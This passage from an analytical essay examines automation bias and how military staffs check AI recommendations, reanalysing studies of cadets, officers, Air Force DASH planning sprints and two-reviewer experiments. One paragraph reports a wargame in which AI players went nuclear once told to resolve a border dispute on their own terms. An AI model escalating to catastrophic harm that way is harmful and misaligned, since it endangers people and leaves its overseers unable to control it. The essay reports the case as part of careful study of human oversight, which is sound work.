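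Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background by combining their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Their statistical model predicted that people with the lowest scores would switch after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They explain this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this account, complete newcomers are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

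The curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it counts switches from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean less automation bias, more algorithm aversion or some of each. The 16% is also an extrapolation, since the published coefficients produce it only for a score of 1 and nobody scored above about 0.9. At the highest scores people reached, the same coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no AI background. The unadjusted averages rise and then fall, so switching probably peaks at intermediate scores, but the evidence that experts switch less than newcomers is weak.

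A result in the appendix comes closer to measuring calibration. Horowitz and Kahn examined how people who had done badly during practice switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among those with little AI background, about half of these switches were improvements, roughly what switching at random would achieve. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people choose when to take advice, at least if they are unsure of their own judgment.

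### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

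Kahn and colleagues focused on the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide. They counted switching to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias, and not switching after a correct one as algorithm aversion.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| "Automation bias" | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
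| Predicted chance of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets also paid attention to how much testing the adviser had undergone. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had completed its testing and in 4.6% when it had not. Civilians barely distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. It made little difference to the cadets whether the adviser was an AI or a human. (The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about double the 6.5% and 11.6% in its text, with no explanation. The cadets switched much less on either count.)

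Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The cadets' response to testing was sensible, since they knew almost nothing else about the adviser, but they were responding only to a description. The experimenters set the correctness of the advice at random, so the thoroughly tested and untested advisers were each right about half the time. The cadets could not discover this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any adviser appeared. The experiment therefore cannot show whether cadets would adjust their trust to a system's real accuracy as they gained experience with it.

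### What the percentages count

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% probably understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals they are based on must include rounds with right advice as well as wrong. Each person completed five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds had AI advice. That gives about 524 rounds with advice for the cadets and 1,560 for the civilians, close to the totals of 516 and 1,592 in the results.

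If half the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds, or 8%, and the civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18%. Kahn and colleagues' regression, which they restricted to rounds with wrong advice, gave almost identical rates of 8.3% and 18.2%. By either calculation, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians.

This finding is less certain than the paper's main test suggests. That test gives a p-value below 0.001, but it treats every round as independent even though each person completed several. The regression accounts for the repeated rounds, and its coefficient and standard error imply a p-value of about 0.01. The cadets' estimate is also based on only 20 errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 12.1%, compared with 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians.

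The algorithm aversion figures have a more serious problem. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft and then heard the AI agree had no reason to change his answer, but the published definition counts him as having rejected right advice. The 229 cases of "aversion" would make up 89% of the roughly 258 rounds in which the AI's advice was right. If all of these were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, on a task where guessing is right 50% of the time and they had scored 77% in practice. Most of the cases must have been cadets who already agreed with the AI.

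Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of a system from confidence in one's own answer, but they conclude that both cadets and civilians were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The figures do not support that conclusion, and they do not show that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms. A proper measure would count only people who kept a wrong first answer after the AI gave them the right one.

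### Skill, training or something else

The civilians scored 52% in practice on a task with two possible answers, little better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets may have followed less wrong advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, whatever they thought of AI. Horowitz and Kahn's full sample fits this explanation. After AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched their answers 18% of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25% of the time.

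The gap between cadets and civilians remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that skill doesn't explain all of it. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment probably removed only part of its effect. Skill could also have put the cadets at a disadvantage, because people whose first answers are usually right have more chances to abandon a correct answer after wrong advice. The comparison may therefore understate how well the cadets resisted such advice.

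Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, explains the difference, but they concede that they cannot prove it. The experiment had no untrained cadets to compare with the trained ones. The cadets did know more about AI, with about 14% answering both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original 9,000 civilians. But once the regression accounted for which group a person belonged to, AI background did not predict errors. With so few errors, the regression could have missed a modest effect, but the result does not directly support the idea that knowing about AI helped the cadets avoid errors.

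The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT and similar tools had become common. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but whether people then accept an AI's advice could well depend on what they have seen AI do. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for nationality. It did adjust for age and sex, which matters because 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

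Even if the cadets' advantage is real, it may not carry over to a staff. According to Defense One (2026), one hypothesis behind the study was that the pressures of battle would make military users more likely to trust faulty software. The experiment imposed a short time limit, but its participants faced no danger or competing duties. Each cadet worked alone on a single picture and had a guide to check it against, so the task was about as far from staff work as the older laboratory experiments were.

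The experiment also left out omission errors. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so Kahn and colleagues could not see whether they would have searched less carefully after coming to expect a warning. Omission errors were common among Skitka's aided students. A cadet who resists wrong advice about an aircraft on the screen could still overlook one the software never displayed.

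### Stated trust among officers

In the West Point data, a general trust score was also a poor guide to behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' trust in AI averaged 0.61 and the civilians' 0.59, yet the civilians followed wrong advice more than twice as often. The groups differed far more on a single question, whether AI is more accurate than people. Among the civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

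The studies of more senior officers have relied on stated trust. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. These officers are older and more experienced than cadets, and the services choose future generals and admirals from among them. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that this was a convenience sample of nearly 100 officers and does not represent the US military.

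The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of something and estimate how much each one affects people's judgment. Every officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which Army forces used a new AI technology. The scenarios varied the technology's precision, autonomy, purpose and contribution to the mission, the number of civilians killed and soldiers saved, the rules governing the technology, the platform that carried it and the other countries that had adopted it. The officers rated their trust from one to five, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

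Trust rose with precision, from 0.59 at the lowest level to 0.70 at the highest. It was higher when a person shared control with the system (0.68) than when the system was fully autonomous (0.59). Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation than under none. The number of civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of deaths than at the lowest, nearly three times the difference between the lowest and highest precision.

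This suggests that officers do care about accuracy, but the ratings do not measure calibration. An officer might expect a weapon to hit its target 99 times in 100 and still rate it low because its use kills hundreds of civilians. The officer would be judging whether the weapon is acceptable, and could still have estimated its performance accurately. The scenarios also included the outcome of using each technology, which a staff cannot know when it receives a recommendation. Lushenko applies the results to strategic decision-making, but the scenarios were about a technology that Army forces use in war and included no plan or forecast for the officers to accept or reject.

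In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when these contributed most to the mission. This can be consistent with the caution of the West Point cadets, because Lushenko compared cadets with senior officers, while Kahn and colleagues compared cadets with civilians. Cadets who accept a less accurate system may also be well calibrated, since they may know how often it fails and think the benefit outweighs the errors.

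Kahn and colleagues interpret this line of research, which includes *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, more cautiously. They take it to show that military users trust AI in principle but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it. Senior British officers may think similarly. Lushenko reports that Miron and colleagues found in 2025 that officers at the UK's Joint Services Command and Staff College weighed largely the same factors as his American sample.

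Officers may also approve a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls this a serious problem. But approving a technology is different from relying on a particular recommendation, and an officer who supports buying a route planner may still overrule it. Kahn and colleagues described their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they proposed similar experiments with mid-career and senior officers. Such experiments would need to record each officer's own answer before the advice arrives, use systems that differ in accuracy, and let officers work with them long enough to notice the difference.

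## How can a staff check an AI recommendation before acting on it?

The experimenters at West Point could score every answer because they knew which aircraft were hostile. The logistics officer in the convoy headquarters does not know whether the proposed route is right. At six in the evening, he has colleagues he can ask and perhaps half an hour for validation, which means checking whether a particular recommendation is sound enough to act on. Six checks would cover most of what can go wrong with the river road. They are ordinary planning practice, but nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on a staff that uses AI.

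### Where the data came from

The officer can start by checking the age and source of the data, in this case a single bridge record. He needs to know when somebody last looked at the bridge, which may be long before the software last refreshed its display. The acceptable age depends on how fast conditions change. If a bridge has a 1% chance per day of becoming unusable in dry weather, a three-day-old record will be wrong about 3% of the time. If a flood raises the chance to 20% per day, the same record will be wrong almost half the time.

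Several reports can also repeat a single observation. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose an urgent response. The exercise label is lost, and an officer receives three consistent products that all derive from one fictional event. A similar error occurred without AI on 9 November 1979, when a recorded attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of North American air defence. Aircraft took off in response, and built-in checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes.

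Checking the inputs catches stale, duplicated and mislabelled data. It misses recent records that are false, and it can't reveal information the system never had. The officer would learn that the bridge record is three days old, but not that a pier has cracked. He still has to open the message log or call the engineers to find that out, and the old date gives him a reason to do so.

### Limits and assumptions

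The staff next checks hard constraints, the limits that a plan either meets or breaks. The trucks need enough fuel for the distance, the bridge has to bear a loaded tanker, and the convoy has to arrive by six. Weather can close a road or block a sensor's view, and every weapon has a maximum range. Some legal limits are just as firm, such as the ban on directing attacks at civilians, but others require judgment. If the fires cell wants to shell an enemy position near a village to protect the convoy, it has to decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

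This check catches impossible plans quickly, but only if the figures are right. If the recorded limit for the bridge is 50 tonnes and a loaded truck weighs 35, the river road passes the check, even though the bridge has cracked since the limit was recorded. A plan can also meet every limit and still be a poor one.

A plan also depends on assumptions that nobody can confirm yet, such as that the depot will finish loading on time or that the enemy has not noticed the crossing. For each one, the officer can ask whether the recommendation would change if it were false. Suppose a closed bridge would delay the convoy by 24 hours, while the hill road always adds two hours. The hill road is then better whenever the chance of a closed bridge exceeds 2 ÷ 24, or about 8%. The officer doesn't know the exact chance, but the record is three days old and there has been a flood since, so he can be fairly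 sure it is higher than 8%.

Working through the assumptions can also expose a preference built into the software, such as a heavy weight on speed, but it misses any assumption that nobody thinks to list. For example, an officer who has never seen a flood damage a bridge pier may not list the assumption that the bridge is intact.

### A separate estimate and an opponent

The officer can also compare the recommendation with his own estimate. He has to make it before he opens the system's output, so this step starts before the others. The estimate can be as short as a choice of road and the main reason for it. If the two differ, he has a reason to look further. Over several months, the headquarters would also collect officers' answers from before and after they saw the recommendations, data that most studies of military trust lack.

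If he bases his estimate on the same bridge record, however, he will agree with the system and be wrong for the same reason. He may also give up a correct estimate, as pathologists sometimes did in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment.

Wargaming the plan could show that forty trucks arriving at one crossing at 3 a.m. make an easy target. But players usually take physical facts as given, as the convoy staff did with the bridge. To avoid this, the staff can let the officer who plays the enemy challenge the plan's assumptions too, for example by announcing that the bridge is down.

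Developers are now automating the wargame as well. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US Defense Department project meant to draft plans and orders using language models and to wargame courses of action automatically. If the software tests a plan on the same data it used to write the plan, an incorrect record about a bridge will go undetected at both stages.

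A game's setup can also affect its result. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They avoided war in the first version, and again after one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers explicitly told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game went nuclear. The designers ran each version only a few times and concede that they cannot say what caused the difference.

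A bad plan can look good when it is tested against a weak opponent. *Integration Over Numbers* (Defense.info, 2026) reports that when a German project simulated fights between fleets of uncrewed vessels, tactics from language models usually lost to tactics from specialised AI agents. Fleet tactics differ greatly from convoy planning, but a staff whose plan beats an enemy played by a language model should not assume the plan would beat a competent one.

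### When to reopen the decision

Before accepting the route, the officer should write down what would change his mind, who will watch for it and when it will be too late to change. Suppose the river road takes four hours and the hill road six. The trucks must leave by midnight to arrive on time by the hill road, so until then any report about the bridge should go straight to him.

These conditions catch changes that happen after the decision, which an earlier check cannot catch. They miss anything nobody is watching and can miss earlier reports. The patrol reported the crack in the afternoon, so an officer who waits only for new reports will never hear about it.

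### What a staff can and cannot verify

A staff can check the river road by sending someone to the bridge, and it can often check an identification in a similar way. If software labels a vehicle as an enemy tank, a drone operator may be able to get a better view. If the label is wrong, developers can use the error to improve the software.

Suppose the system also forecasts that the enemy will attack the forward brigade from the north at dawn. The staff can check the evidence behind the forecast, such as bridging equipment moving up, but the same evidence would fit a feint. Even the outcome may not show whether the forecast was sound. If no attack comes, the forecast may have been wrong from the start, or the enemy may have seen the brigade preparing and called off the attack.

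In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the US Army War College, borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer that more data can help find, while a mystery has no objectively correct solution. Pfaff thinks accuracy scores work for puzzles such as identifying vehicles, but are least helpful for plans and judgments of enemy intent. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation.

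He therefore wants commanders to judge whether the whole system of people, software, data and procedures fits its environment. He describes three kinds of fit:

- **Representational fit** is whether the system detects relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, at a reasonable cost in effort.
- **Inferential fit** is whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that suit the context and can guide action.
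- **Output and adaptive fit** is whether those explanations support timely decisions, and whether feedback leads the staff to revise its picture and reconsider its options.

Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for drift. They would then come to trust the system much as people trust their senses, through constant use. Pfaff points out that predators only have to catch enough prey to survive, so their senses don't have to be perfect.

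A more reliable system can be safer even if people miss more of its errors. If a system is wrong 10% of the time and people miss 30% of its errors, 3% of its recommendations are undetected errors. If a better system is wrong 1% of the time and people miss 90% of its errors, 0.9% of its recommendations are undetected errors. Pfaff also cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. In this example, that would be true only if the better system's errors did much more harm, or if people started using it for riskier decisions.

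### Measuring fit

Pfaff's commentary, which introduces a longer monograph, gives no measures or thresholds for fit, but a staff could devise some. To measure representational fit, it could list 20 events it later confirmed, such as road closures, and count how many were on the common operational picture when someone needed them. The cracked pier would count as a miss. To measure adaptive fit, it could time how long a new report takes to change a plan.

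Inferential fit is harder to check, because a plausible explanation can be wrong and language models produce plausible explanations easily. A staff could attach probabilities to its forecasts and score them afterwards. If it gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about 14 should happen. If each event's true chance were 50%, 14 or more would still happen about 6% of the time, so even twenty such forecasts give only a rough test.

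All of these measures count how often a headquarters is right or prompt over repeated cases, so they still measure reliability, but for the whole headquarters instead of the software alone. Fit also requires reliable parts. If most of a headquarters' bridge records are wrong, it cannot represent its roads accurately, however well its people adapt. Judgments about mysteries also depend on answers to puzzles, since a staff can't reason well about why the enemy has moved if it is wrong about where he is.

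Pfaff also draws too sharp a line between puzzles and mysteries. A staff can't verify on Monday where the enemy will attack on Tuesday, but it usually knows by Wednesday, so it can score such forecasts together after the fact. Whether a campaign will break the enemy's will is closer to a true mystery.

His argument is strongest against testing software in isolation. The route planner might easily pass such a test, because it chooses well from the records it has. Only a test of the whole headquarters would reveal that the patrol's report never reaches the planner. But adaptation needs feedback, and while a predator may chase prey every day, a staff may plan only a few major operations against the same enemy, who is also adapting, so exercises would have to supply most of the practice.

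### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) have produced some of the few public statistics on AI recommendations for military planning. In each two-week sprint, software developers work beside military operators to build tools for one part of battle management.

At DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in the summer of 2025, six industry teams and one military team built software to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. The release describes accuracy as "on par with human performance" and adds that, in one case, a single change to the algorithm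 would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, though the higher figure is a projection.

Two officers gave different figures for the software's speed and the number of options it produced. In DefenseScoop, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the sprints, said that the machines were 16 times faster than people and produced 30 times as many solutions. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while operators took 16 minutes to produce three. By Claude's figures, the software was about 120 times faster but produced only about three times as many options. The officers may have been measuring different things, such as the time the software takes to calculate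 and the time a crew takes to decide with its help.

Claude also said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. A check of hard constraints should catch this, but only if someone considers the weapon's sensor and the weather together. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that such subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

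In DASH-3, held that autumn, seven teams built tools to generate courses of action, and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced options in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

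The published accounts omit how judges decided that an option was viable, whether they knew who had produced it, the number of options and crews, and the results of the weaker tools. These gaps matter a good deal because the headline figure comes from the best of seven tools. Suppose all seven were equally good, with 90% of their options truly viable, and judges scored 30 options from each. The best score would still be at least 29 out of 30 (about 97%) roughly three times in four. With thousands of options from each tool, luck would explain almost none of the result.

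Comparing the best tool with people in general also gives the software an advantage. Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both people and software received about 20 pages of background, but the best tool's developers had standardised all the data and adapted the spreadsheets and written guidance for the tool. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

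DASH-3 also did not show that developers had fixed the weather problem. According to Henley, the simulation did not fully include weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but the release does not describe how the team looked for them.

The most useful missing figure is the number of bad recommendations the operators caught. The Air Force may have this figure, because the final demonstrations in DASH-2 compared crews with and without software, but it does not appear to have published it in a technical report.

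Later sprints have not filled the gap. In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger experiment called MASH, which linked three kinds of tool, for proposing actions against a target, matching those actions with weapons or other capabilities, and adding supporting forces. Henley, in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, quotes a captain as saying that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and a week later completed five or six in that time with the software. A week's practice may account for some of the gain.

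Linking tools can also compound their errors. If three linked tools are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the final result is right only about 73% of the time. At 97% each, that rises to about 91%. The Air Force has published no such figures for MASH. In July, Ohlund said that data analysis was still under way but that early trends showed faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes another sprint, which ended by September, and mentions workload data but no accuracy results.

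### Three hundred options and ten hours

In DASH-2, the software produced 6,000 solutions for 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 options per problem. If an officer spent two minutes on each option, an illustrative figure, one problem would take ten hours and all 20 would take 200 hours.

A staff can find an option that works without checking them all. If 70% are valid and the officer picks them at random, he will find a valid one after about 1.4 checks on average, or just under three minutes. He needs the ten hours only if he wants to know which option is best. In practice he would probably rely on the software's ranking, which in DASH-2 took account of the commander's intent.

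Checking only the top five takes ten minutes. If their errors were independent, the chance that all five were invalid would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. But options from the same program are likely to share flaws. If the program doesn't account for cloud and ranks infrared weapons highly, all five may fail for the same reason on a cloudy day. Five options that use different weapons or data would be a better sample than the top five.

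Quick checks also let some errors through. If 30% of the options are invalid and a two-minute check catches four in five of them, about 8% of the options that pass are still invalid, assuming the officer never rejects a valid one.

A program could reduce the work by discarding every option that breaks a known limit, such as one that uses an infrared weapon in heavy cloud. If 20 of the 300 remain, checking them takes 40 minutes. Software is well suited to this screening because it applies the same rules to every option, however long the list.

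But screening hides some decisions from the officer. Somebody has to choose the rules and the data they use, and a filter that relies on the three-day-old bridge record will pass the river road every time. Whoever writes the rules may also turn a preference into a limit. If a rule discards any route that takes over an hour longer than the fastest, the hill road disappears, and the officer sees 20 options that all use the river road, with different departure times and spacing between trucks. He appears to have plenty of choice, but the person who wrote the rule has already ruled out the hill road.

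The software should show how many options each rule removed, and officers should sometimes examine the discarded options. If they looked at 60 random discards and found no good option, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the discards were good. If there were 280 discards, as many as 13 could still be good. Officers can also enter options they know to be bad and see whether the filter removes them.

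### Why some checks are harder than others

A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera suggests that the design of a check matters, as well as the time it takes. They compared 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated each task for verification complexity, roughly the mental work needed to confirm that the automation is right. When people showed automation bias despite having only one task, that task typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and was hard to verify.

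Skitka's students could check a recommendation by glancing at one gauge. To catch the infrared error in DASH-2, an operator has to combine the weapon's sensor type, the target and the weather. Each fact may be easy to find, but no single fact is enough to reveal the error. A full course of action contains dozens of such combinations.

The review found an association between complexity and automation bias, but it cannot prove that complexity causes the bias, because the studies were very different and few of them tested the bias against a control condition. If complexity is the cause, making each check simpler will help more than giving officers more time. The route system could show the truck's weight, the bridge's limit and the date of the last inspection on one line, so the logistics officer would not have to search three databases.

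### What earlier testing adds

Testing before a system enters service can show how often it was right and under which conditions, but not whether tonight's case resembles the test cases. Suppose the route system chose a passable road 95 times in 100 in testing, but always with bridge records less than a day old. That result would give little reassurance about a three-day-old record after a flood. Similarly, DASH-3's 97% was achieved with carefully prepared data, so a staff that feeds raw message logs into the same tool cannot expect the same performance.

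Tests of a model's general tendencies cannot verify a particular recommendation either. Drinkall's benchmark assesses legal risk and moral harm when language models advise on military decisions. A headquarters might avoid a model that scores poorly, but a good score could not establish that a particular fire plan is lawful.

Some organisations decide where people must check an AI system's work as they gain experience with it. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command watches its software agents' work, retrains them when needed and plans to expand their autonomy gradually. For now, a person remains involved in all of the agents' work. This approach suits frequent tasks with results that people can verify quickly. It is much less suited to courses of action, which are infrequent and slow to verify. A software update may also make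 part of the earlier record irrelevant.

A list of the conditions in which the system failed its tests would be more useful to the logistics officer than an average score. If the list includes recent floods, he has a reason to call the engineers before the route goes on the shared map.

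## Do several reviewers catch more AI errors than one?

Experiments only partly support the expectation that a staff is safer than a lone officer because more people see each recommendation. In the convoy headquarters, the river road recommendation passed through four cells, and any of them could have stopped it. Two people who inspect something separately find more than one person does, but two who monitor automation together while busy with other work often find little or nothing extra. Most of the experiments used students in pairs, so they provide little evidence about large headquarters.

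### What a second reviewer can add

If two reviewers each miss 30% of the errors in a system's recommendations, and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the errors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) uses the same figures for the ideal case, in which a second person raises detection from 70% to 91% and a third raises it to 97.3%.

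In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses a share *m*, then

*share missed by both = m² + c × m × (1 − m)*

where *c* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same errors. For *m* = 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.21*c*. At a correlation of 0.5 the pair misses 19.5% of errors, about twice the ideal figure, and at a correlation of 1 it misses 30%, so the second reviewer has added nothing.

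The formula takes *m* as given, but people may also check less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking.

### Two-person crews

In a study published in 2000 with Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, Skitka tested 144 students in the flight simulation she had used to study automated aids. Of these, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. One member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. As in the earlier experiment, the aid failed to report six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

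On average, crews missed 1.85 of the silent events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Neither having a second person nor a prompt to verify each instruction made a significant difference to either number. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions crews followed, but not the number of events they missed.

If a person working alone misses 1.85 of the six events, two full, independent monitors would together miss only about 0.6, roughly 1.3 fewer. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large, though it could have failed to detect a benefit of half an event. The co-pilots were also not full monitors, because they had sums to do and had to get the pilot to act on anything they noticed.

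In a companion simulation at NASA, apparently the one that Mosier and colleagues published in 2001, crews of pilots still made the errors. According to Skitka, the simulation had no group of pilots working alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much the second pilot helped.

### Leaving the check to a partner

Social loafing means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Skitka's experiment did not record how often each student looked at the gauges, so it could not show whether loafing explained the result. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey recorded how often each participant checked the readings. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant with three tasks, one of which was to check an automated process by opening two readings. Half believed they alone were responsible for this check, and half believed they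 shared it with a partner behind a partition.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 cases, while people with a partner checked 85. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different cases, but the difference from the solo average was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, though the loss here seems to have been smaller. Two people who each worked as hard as the solo participants and chose cases independently would have covered about 137, so the pairs still achieved roughly half of the possible gain. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of that size. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how many cases people checked, not how many errors they caught.

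Two other studies included automation failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found that people with a partner checked less and were more likely to miss a surprise failure. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who expected only their team's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the team did no better than one person. When people expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and teams did better than one person.

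A loss of that size removes much of the benefit of adding a second reviewer. If a reviewer who catches 70% of errors alone catches a quarter fewer with a partner, his rate falls to 52.5%. Two such reviewers would together miss 23% of errors even if their misses were independent. If their misses had a correlation of only 0.3, they would miss 30%, the same as one reviewer working alone.

Adding reviewers can make a team catch fewer errors. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who studies redundancy in nuclear security, in which larger crews become less reliable than one operator because each new member lowers everybody's effort. For example, if one person catches 70% of errors and each added colleague lowers everyone's detection rate by 15 percentage points, two people together catch 80%, three catch 78% and four catch 68%.

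### When two inspections do find more

Cymek's 2024 experiments are the best evidence for a second reviewer. Participants searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare target letter. In the first experiment, some worked alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team whose members could not see each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and the combined teams found 71%. Team members worked as hard as people working alone, and the group averages imply that the correlation between team members' misses was less than 0.1.

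In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspectors. They spent less time on each image than the first inspectors did (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but teams still found far more than individuals did in the last set of images, where the marks were missing. Teams also raised more false alarms in both experiments.

These inspectors had no other tasks, and the targets were hard enough that one careful person would miss many of them. The chemical plant operators had competing tasks and a check that one diligent person could complete. A staff also has competing tasks, but some of its checks are hard, so its results could resemble those of either experiment. The inspectors worked separately, and a headquarters can copy this by having two officers examine a route before either hears the other's opinion.

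### Why a staff misses the same errors

Reviewers in a staff usually see the software's answer before they form their own. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested how this can affect a check by having 42 students look for defects in images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected and marked the boards. The robot was right throughout the first three quarters of the task and then missed five defects. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and did not rush, so the students with the robot were probably looking at the defects without paying full attention. A headquarters would not detect this kind of lapse by logging how long its officers spend on each check.

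Reviewers who use the same data have the same gaps in what they can check. Suppose that 20% of a system's errors come from records that nobody in the headquarters can check against another source, and that each reviewer independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 30% of all errors. Two reviewers together miss about 21%, and three miss just over 20%. Adding more reviewers cannot bring the rate below 20%. Giving one reviewer access to a new source, such as patrol reports, could help more than adding ten reviewers.

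Differences in rank can keep a reviewer from reporting an error. Group members often agree in public with a more powerful majority while privately disagreeing. If a colonel has praised the river road, the sergeant who read about the cracked pier may assume he knows something she doesn't and say nothing, so the staff acts as if nobody had noticed the error.

Staff cells may also assume that another cell has done the checking. The fires cell can reasonably expect logistics to have checked the bridge, and logistics can expect the same of intelligence, which has the drone. Unlike the partners in the chemical plant, these cells have different jobs, so each has a plausible reason to think that another cell is responsible for the check.

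### The Army War College game

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that followed a flawed AI recommendation in a planning game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The team members were students on a course for theater army staff officers. They had Donovan, a Scale AI tool that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of what the organisers had seen in earlier experiments, they at first discouraged the team from using the tool. As soon as the organisers allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan.

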